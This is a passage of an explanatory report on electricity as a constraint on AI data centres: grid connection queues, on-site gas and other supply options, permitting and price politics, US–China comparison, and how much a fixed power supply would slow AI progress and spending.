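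Location adds to the problem. S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand* compares about 85 GW of data-centre requests with expected generation in 2030 and finds a national deficit of only 15 GW. But much of the spare capacity is in regions where few developers want to build, and many planned sites are in crowded areas such as PJM's territory.

Before connecting a data centre or power plant, the grid operator simulates the network at peak demand. If the new connection would overload a line or transformer, the applicant usually has to wait for an upgrade. Many applicants withdraw when they learn the cost, and the operator may then have to repeat its studies for everyone behind them in the queue. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. The typical wait for a new power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

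Long waits encourage developers to apply in several places at once, which makes the waits longer. Developers have requested 1,066 GW of connections for American data centres, but the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to only about 28% of that, according to TechRadar's *How do you know what's real?*. When the utility Exelon began requiring financial guarantees, its estimate of highly probable data-centre demand fell from 18 GW to 11 GW.

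Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in the queue so that the most valuable projects go first. That should help, but faster studies wouldn't get every plant built. In PJM, about 57 GW of new power plants have completed their studies and have signed or been offered connection agreements. Since 2020, developers there have cancelled about 24 GW of plants after signing, mostly because of trouble with permits, equipment or finance.

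### On-site gas

The fastest way around the queue is to build a power plant next to the data centre. xAI used rented gas turbines to open a 140-megawatt site in 122 days. This was unusual at the time but is now common. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site equipment to power AI, including 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026.

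Developers avoid much of the turbine shortage by buying smaller machines. Small turbines cost about $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt and took 12 to 36 months to arrive, according to December 2025 figures from Pandey and colleagues. Engines like those in ships cost $1,700 to $2,000 and took 15 to 24 months. Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, cost $3,000 to $4,000 but take only weeks to install. The large plants that utilities prefer use less fuel per kilowatt-hour but take about two years to build after the turbines arrive.

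An isolated plant also needs spare machines, because it can't draw power from the grid when one fails. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a site that needs 200 megawatts and installs 26 engines of 11 megawatts each, or 286 megawatts. Normally, 23 of them run at about 80% of full power, and if one stops, the others increase their output slightly. The remaining three cover for engines under repair.

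OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is due to have 2.3 GW of engines to power 1.4 GW of computing equipment. Most of the difference covers cooling on hot days, and the rest is spare capacity. At the same ratio, the 75 GW of generating equipment on order could power about 46 GW of computing, nearly as much as all the AI data centres running today.

Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an isolated plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing. Writing this off over five years would add $1 billion a year, or about 15%, to the $6.6 billion in the example above. This overstates the cost, because a gas plant can run for much longer than that. Some developers also save money by accepting more interruptions. The grid supplies power 99.93% of the time on average, while many of Meta's AI sites aim for only 99% and do without backup generators.

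Many of the orders are not yet working plants. By the end of 2026, only about 3 GW of American computing capacity will run on on-site power. A developer needs a customer to get a loan, a credible schedule to get a customer, and money for deposits to get a credible schedule. Some projects have failed, and their turbines are now for sale second-hand. All these counts come from SemiAnalysis, which sells its data to companies in the industry, so independent figures would be useful. But the use of on-site power is clearly growing. Epoch AI wrote in October 2025 that it knew of no plan for more than 1 GW of off-grid power at an AI site, and less than a year later the Shackelford campus was about to start operating.

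### Solar, batteries and nuclear power

Solar panels and batteries are much easier to get than large gas turbines, and SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add more than 20 GW of each per year. They are less useful for a load that runs day and night. If panels average 20% of their capacity, a site that draws 1 GW needs 5 GW of panels, plus around 17 gigawatt-hours of batteries to last the night. At $1 per watt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, both rough assumptions, that would cost about $8.4 billion. The site would still need gas or the grid for long cloudy spells.

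Adding more solar to a grid also helps less and less, because all the panels produce electricity at the same time of day. As solar output in Texas grew more than sevenfold between 2020 and 2025, the price of electricity at 1 p.m. fell from 93% of the day's highest price to 39%. Adding more four-hour batteries likewise helps less once a grid has enough to cover short peaks, because the remaining danger is a longer shortage that they cannot cover.

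Nuclear plants run steadily, but they won't add much supply this decade. CSIS listed three closed American reactors that could restart, with a combined capacity of about 2.2 GW, and more than 3 GW of possible upgrades at working plants. The power company Constellation planned to spend $800 million on upgrades that would add 135 MW, or about $5,900 per kilowatt. CSIS doesn't expect new types of reactor to contribute significantly until the mid-2030s.

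Buying power from an existing nuclear plant is quicker, and Amazon plans to take 1.2 GW from the Comanche Peak plant in Texas by 2032. But this adds no electricity to the system, so other customers need a replacement for whatever the data centre takes.

### Switching off at peak hours

A cheaper approach is to use the grid's idle capacity and stop when other customers need it. Researchers estimated in 2025 that the American grid could supply another 76 GW of data centres if they reduced their annual energy use by 0.25% at the right times. That is almost as much as the 85 GW of requests in S&P Global's comparison, and it is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year:

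0.0025 × 8,760 hours ≈ 22 hours

Losing 22 hours of computing would cost the $30 billion site about $17 million a year, which is tiny compared with $5 billion for a power plant. A site with batteries or generators might not have to stop computing.

Ostrovsky says that if this were easy, data centres would already be doing it. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues are also cautious, because contracts and market rules would have to change first. A cloud company that has promised its customers constant service can't simply switch off their servers, and a grid operator needs to know that the site will respond every time. The national estimate of 76 GW doesn't mean that a particular power line has room for a particular data centre. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that operators can send some requests to regions with more spare power, but that data centres will still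 need new firm supply.

Texas has begun to put the idea into practice. In May 2026, regulators approved a 760-megawatt campus beside an existing gas plant on condition that it cut its demand or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of an order. Under rules that took effect in July, a developer that brings its own generators can also connect a site by promising never to take more than a set amount from the grid. For example, a 1,000-megawatt site might draw at most 100 megawatts from the grid and generate the rest.

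### Training across several sites

The largest training runs could need 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than any American power plant can produce. Epoch AI's study of decentralised training shows how a developer could get that much power by splitting a run across 23 sites near gas plants in the eastern United States. Each site has 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre would link them.

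Each site holds a copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data. After every step, the sites exchange their results and update all the copies together, so the question is whether the exchange takes too long. Epoch AI's example is an enormous model with 72 trillion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, each exchange involves about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bits:

1.2 × 10¹⁵ bits ÷ 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second ≈ 0.2 seconds

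Light takes another 0.02 seconds to travel through the fibre. Each training step takes 4.8 seconds, so a 100-day run would take only about five days longer even if computing stopped during each exchange.

The connection would need 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates the whole network would cost $410 million. That is less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and an even smaller share once chips are included.

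Actual projects would be harder than the example, because the developer would need permits in many states, more points could fail, and the gas plants may not have that much power to offer. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses until they can't find enough power. But its *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes Microsoft and Google already building gigawatt sites that they can link together. Inference is easier to spread out than training, because each request needs only one copy of the model.

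### Building abroad or in orbit

Companies can also build where power is easier to get, but other countries have queues and disputes too. In June, 315 data centres in Britain were waiting for grid connections. Google recently stopped work on two sites in Finland after local protests led to an environmental review. The Persian Gulf has plenty of energy and money, but Epoch AI warned in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt investment in the region, though it would probably not derail the growth of AI computing.

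Google is exploring solar-powered data centres in orbit, where sunlight is constant and there are no neighbours to object, but these won't relieve the shortages of the next few years.

| Option | Potential capacity | Cost | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site gas | 75 GW of equipment on order | About $5 billion per GW of computing | 12–36 months for turbines, 15–24 for engines |
| Solar with batteries | Over 20 GW of each added per year | Roughly $8 billion per GW of steady supply | Quicker than a large gas plant, but needs backup |
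| Nuclear restarts and upgrades | Over 5 GW | About $6 billion per GW in one upgrade | Mostly by 2030 |
| Switching off at peaks | 76 GW | About $17 million a year per GW in lost computing | Depends on new rules and contracts |
| Linked training sites | 10 GW in Epoch AI's example | $410 million for the network | Depends on permits and sites |

These capacities can't be added together. A site that stops drawing grid power at peak hours may use on-site gas to keep running, and linking sites produces no electricity.

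### Permits, bills and opposition

Air-pollution rules are a common obstacle for on-site gas. American regulators calculate how much a plant would emit if it ran at full power all year. If it would emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant, it usually needs a full review, which includes air-quality modelling and public comment and can take years. Developers can stay below the limit by agreeing to run the plant for fewer hours or by choosing fuel cells, which produce very little pollution apart from carbon dioxide.

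They can also put the power plant in a different state. xAI's Colossus 2 is in Memphis, Tennessee, but its power plant is across the border in Mississippi, a few hundred metres away. Mississippi let the plant's turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit, and in March 2026 it approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines. Opponents are challenging the exemption in federal court. Residents have reason to worry, because levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply near xAI's first Memphis site after its turbines arrived.

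Household bills may be an even bigger political problem. Residential electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*. It isn't clear how much of this is due to AI. Between 2020 and 2025, prices often rose more slowly than average in states with many data centres, probably because utilities could spread their fixed costs over more sales. But in early 2026, an independent monitor blamed data centres for up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest.

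Doubling electricity prices would add about a tenth to an AI company's costs, but it would seriously burden many families. AI companies can therefore outbid everyone else for electricity, which is one reason people oppose them.

Regulators are trying to make data centres pay their share of grid costs. When Amazon wanted to take more power directly from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, other utilities objected that it would avoid paying its share. Federal regulators refused the request, and Amazon now pays for delivery like other customers. Such rules protect households and, by the calculation above, AI companies can easily afford them.

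Compensation may not satisfy people who object to the noise, the water use or the data centre itself. The energy analytics firm Orennia estimates that 191 GW of planned American data centres face new risks after November's midterm elections, particularly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Some places have temporarily banned new sites. A Heatmap article listed in Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review* reports on lawsuits challenging such bans as unconstitutional.

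The 191 GW is about four times the capacity of all AI data centres now running, but developers would never have built much of it anyway. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that only 50 to 60% of planned capacity will come online. The reasons it lists include local opposition and shortages of skilled workers and equipment. SemiAnalysis considers many reports of delays overblown. Both can be right, because total capacity can grow quickly even if many planned sites fail.

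### The United States and China

China has far less trouble supplying electricity. In a typical year, its demand grows by about as much as Germany uses. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's central forecast, American data centres increase their demand by a similar amount, about 460 terawatt-hours, over the six years from 2024 to 2030. China's power companies are used to building this fast, while American demand barely grew for almost two decades.

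Even so, China has not turned this advantage into more AI computing, mainly because it lacks advanced chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Weijin Research's *AI's bottleneck is power* (2025), a Chinese analysis, argues that both countries' computing plans depend on electricity, but only the United States has an outright shortage.

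China's cheap and plentiful power would matter more if it could make enough chips of its own, because it could then compensate for their lower efficiency by running more of them, as the second CSIS paper warns. American developers can buy the best chips but have trouble getting enough power, so they have a strong reason to pay for gas engines, spare generators and fibre networks that a Chinese developer with a good grid connection wouldn't need.

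## Would a power limit stop progress in AI or only slow it?

A power limit would slow progress in AI but not stop it. If the world's AI data centres could never draw more power than they can today, AI would probably keep improving at roughly 40 to 90% of its recent pace. The range is wide mainly because it is unclear whether better algorithms depend on ever more computing. Money, memory chips or construction times could also limit AI's growth before power does.

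### Five years at constant power

AI data centres can draw about 50 GW today. Suppose that number never rose. If chips kept completing 40% more operations per joule each year, then after five years the same power would support:

1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4 times as much computing

At 26% a year, the rate for a broader set of GPUs, the gain would be 3.2-fold.

The actual gain would be somewhat smaller, because the average chip in use would get older. Capacity has grown so fast that about two-thirds of it is less than two years old. Under a fixed limit, owners could install new chips only by retiring old ones. If they replaced a fifth of the total each year, computing capacity would grow about 4.2-fold in five years. The industry could afford that. Replacing 10 GW a year would cost at most $500 billion at the International Energy Agency's prices, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*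 (2026) puts total spending on AI chips and data centres at nearly $1 trillion a year.

At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, computing would instead grow almost 100-fold in five years, so the limit would leave the world with about an eighteenth of the computing it would otherwise have. Five years of growth at constant power would equal less than two years at the recent rate.

The leading developers could expand their computing faster than the world total for a while by outbidding other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together used less than half. Much of the rest ran social media recommendation systems and smaller companies' models. Even if total computing stayed flat, OpenAI and Anthropic could in principle expand theirs about fivefold by taking over what everyone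 else uses.

### What better algorithms add

Developers also need less computing each year to train a model of a given ability. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, though better training data is part of it. Multiplying the actual computing by the algorithmic gain gives "effective computing", the amount a developer would have needed to get the same result with the old methods.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Many other estimates are lower. A 2024 study of the main stage of training found a threefold gain, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6.

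| Yearly algorithmic gain | Effective computing after five years at constant power | Pace, compared with computing that grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 times today's | 37% |
| 2-fold | 170 times | 64% |
| 3-fold | 1,300 times | 71% |
| 10-fold | 540,000 times | 82% |
| 50-fold | 1.7 billion times | 88% |

The last column compares growth on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase counts the same. With a tenfold algorithmic gain, for example, effective computing would grow 14-fold a year instead of 25-fold, so the ratio is log 14 ÷ log 25 = 0.82. The five-year totals assume that such gains continue for that long, and nobody knows whether they can.

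The estimates vary so much because developers rarely publish how much computing they used, which leaves researchers with few models to compare. Comparing only two models can be badly misleading. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training computing. If efficiency improved that much every month, it would rise 244-million-fold in a year. Developers can also tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

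The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, makes the effect of a power limit on ability easier to see. The central estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) implies that each doubling of training computing adds about 4.5 points. With an eighteenth of the computing after five years, models would therefore score about 19 points lower. This is a large loss, slightly more than the 16 points separating Claude Opus 4.8 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. But models would still improve by about 33 points over the same five years, even with only a twofold yearly algorithmic gain.

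A fixed power supply could also serve more people. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Better algorithms accounted for about a threefold gain each year, and cheaper hardware and competition accounted for the rest.

### Do better algorithms need more computing?

The table assumes that algorithms would improve as fast at constant power as they do now. They may improve more slowly, because some improvements help only in large training runs, and researchers need computing to find new ones.

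*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on large runs. An earlier study had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the changes from that period in small models and found a combined gain of less than 10-fold.

The biggest gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with transformers, and the gain grew with the size of the training run. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in a run of 3 × 10¹⁶. Measured on a logarithmic scale, this change and a better balance between model size and training data make up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

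If most algorithmic progress works this way, it will slow whenever the growth of computing does. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes this assumption in its forecast of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time. In its formula, the growth of the time horizon slows in proportion to the growth of computing. At constant power, the time horizon would grow at 37% of its recent pace, so if it had been doubling every six months, it would double every 16 months.

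That is probably too pessimistic. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 10²³ operations from experiments of up to about 10¹⁸, and did not test better data or later stages of training. Epoch AI points out that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data. A small model can also learn from a larger one's output. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute, but this required training the larger model first.

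The other concern is experiments, which take most of developers' research computing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and computing as computing became cheaper. In their first model, a 1% fall in the price of computing relative to wages was associated with about 2.6% more computing per employee. If companies can substitute one for the other that easily, they could make up for a shortage of computing with more researchers, including AI ones. In the second model, which counts only experiments close in size to a leading training run, the figure was about zero, which means that extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

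Both results rest on 27 data points and some rough assumptions. For instance, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research computing was always a third of training computing, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio has changed.

Even if the second model is right, a power limit might do less harm than that model suggests. The number of large experiments a company can run depends on the ratio of its research computing to the size of a leading training run. If both grew slowly, the company could run as many large experiments as before. It would run short only if its training runs grew faster than its total computing.

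AI systems now do some of the research themselves, but probably not enough to make up for a power limit. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated that for progress to accelerate without any growth in training computing or human staff, each extra point on the capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by 15%. Recent data suggest the increase is 9% at most. But AI's contribution is growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Under a power limit, those agents would compete with experiments for power.

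### Which limit would come first?

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether the computing used for the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 400 times the estimated number used to train Grok 4, would probably be possible by then. It expected power to be the first limit, followed by the supply of chips.

| Limit | Largest run it would allow by 2030, in operations |
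|---|---|
| Power, spread over many sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Unavoidable delays between steps | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The low ends of the first three ranges are below 2 × 10²⁹, so a shortage of power, chips or data could have proved the forecast wrong.

AI data centre power has grown much faster than the study projected. Its central projection was about 30 GW for American AI data centres by 2030. If the United States has half of the world's capacity, it already has about 25 GW. Publicly known training runs have not kept pace. The largest run would now have to grow about 4.4-fold a year from the size of Grok 4's to reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2030.

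The memory chip shortage could now slow growth before power does, but the supply of processors can still grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing capacity of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Developers are unlikely to run out of text soon. The 2024 study projected that between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens of training data would be available by 2030, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion. Good examples of difficult work are harder to find, and the leading companies spend billions of dollars on them.

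In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year between planning a project and seeing the results. Renting GPUs takes almost no time and buying them takes about six months, but building a data centre takes one to two years and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors want to see a return before they pay for the next step, so each step takes longer than the last. By this argument, the first trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

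That slowdown has not yet appeared at OpenAI, the study's main example. OpenAI's spending on computing had been growing 2.2-fold a year. The company then tripled its data-centre power in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. But OpenAI mostly rents data centres that other companies began building earlier, and the longest delays, for new chip factories, would come only when spending reached about $300 billion.

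### Why growth has slowed since 2023

The growth of new computing capacity fell from about 6-fold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since, but nobody seems to have shown that a lack of power caused the slowdown. Epoch AI, which reported the slower rate in October 2026, describes the growth of 2023 as a surge that followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100. Growth that fast is hard to repeat from a much larger base.

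The money that companies spend accounts for nearly all of the current growth. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has risen by about 70% a year, and a dollar buys 30 to 40% more computing each year:

1.7 × 1.3 to 1.4 ≈ 2.2 to 2.4 times a year

This does not rule out some effect from power, because companies might have spent even more if they could have connected data centres faster. The figures also count chips when manufacturers sell them, so they would not show whether buyers own chips that they cannot yet switch on.

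Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July, so buyers may have been waiting for them.

### How long can companies keep paying?

Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle cannot keep growing at 70% a year for long without outside money. In June, Epoch AI found that the cash their businesses generate was growing by only 23% a year. On those trends, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that it did so in the second quarter. If both trends continued for another two years, spending would be almost twice as high as cash.

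The companies are still very profitable. Oracle had passed the crossover point by June, while Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. Amazon's cash left after capital spending fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026).

Companies can borrow the difference if lenders are willing, as they were in August. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's computing, much of it before the company's revenue rose sharply, and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit. But Anthropic's suppliers had promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. Broadcom backed $30 billion of the debt, most of it at 5.75% interest, while lenders wanted 8.5% for the $4.5 billion it did not back.

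Investors have since become much more nervous. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) describes a day in November when the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index were on course to lose over $2 trillion in market value. Investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would stall data-centre construction. The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose to a record. Shares in CoreWeave and its competitor Nebius had lost at least half their value in a month.

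A one-day fall in share prices does not show that lenders have stopped lending, and the largest companies' shares fell much less. The bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put around 30% of the American data-centre capacity planned for 2028 at risk. If yearly additions had been growing 1.8-fold a year, losing 30% of them would delay growth by about seven months.

Over a longer period, money looks like a firmer limit than electricity. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI computing, they can keep quadrupling their own only if the whole industry more than doubles its spending every year. Spending is already close to 1% of the world economy, so Epoch AI thinks it could keep growing that fast only if AI made the economy grow far faster. Epoch AI still doesn't expect a sudden stop, because companies that spent the same amount every year would continue to add to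 their computing for years.

### The rebound effect

A much more efficient chip might not reduce AI's total electricity use. When each answer costs less, people ask for more answers, and the extra use can cancel the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect, which William Stanley Jevons described for coal in 1865.

Whether a more efficient chip reduces total energy use depends on how much demand grows as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a new chip cuts both the cost and the energy of an answer to a tenth. Total energy use falls by 70% if people then ask for three times as many answers, but triples if they ask for 30 times as many. An increase that large is plausible for AI, because cheaper computing makes new uses affordable, such as coding agents that use hundreds of times as much energy per prompt as a chatbot.

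So far, AI's power use has grown much faster than its efficiency. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's computing grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s to 1.7 million, and its power capacity grew from 0.2 to 1.9 GW. Each watt supported about 1.8 times as much computing, but OpenAI needed more than nine times as much power. Better efficiency was one reason for this growth, but better models and eager investors would have increased demand anyway.

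Over the 2010s, the world's data centres came to do several times as much work, but their electricity use grew very little because efficiency improved about as fast as demand grew.

A chip that cut energy use but no other cost would cause very little rebound. Electricity makes up about 9% of the cost of AI computing, so cutting it to a tenth would make an answer only about 8% cheaper. To cancel the energy saving, that small discount would have to lead people to ask for ten times as many answers. A large rebound is likely only if the chip also makes computing much cheaper to buy, or if power is the main limit on developers.

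If power is the limit, a more efficient chip would probably save no electricity. A developer with a 1 GW grid connection and more customers than it can serve would install more of the new chips and keep drawing 1 GW. Its electricity use would fall only if something else, such as a shortage of memory, money or customers, stopped it from adding chips.
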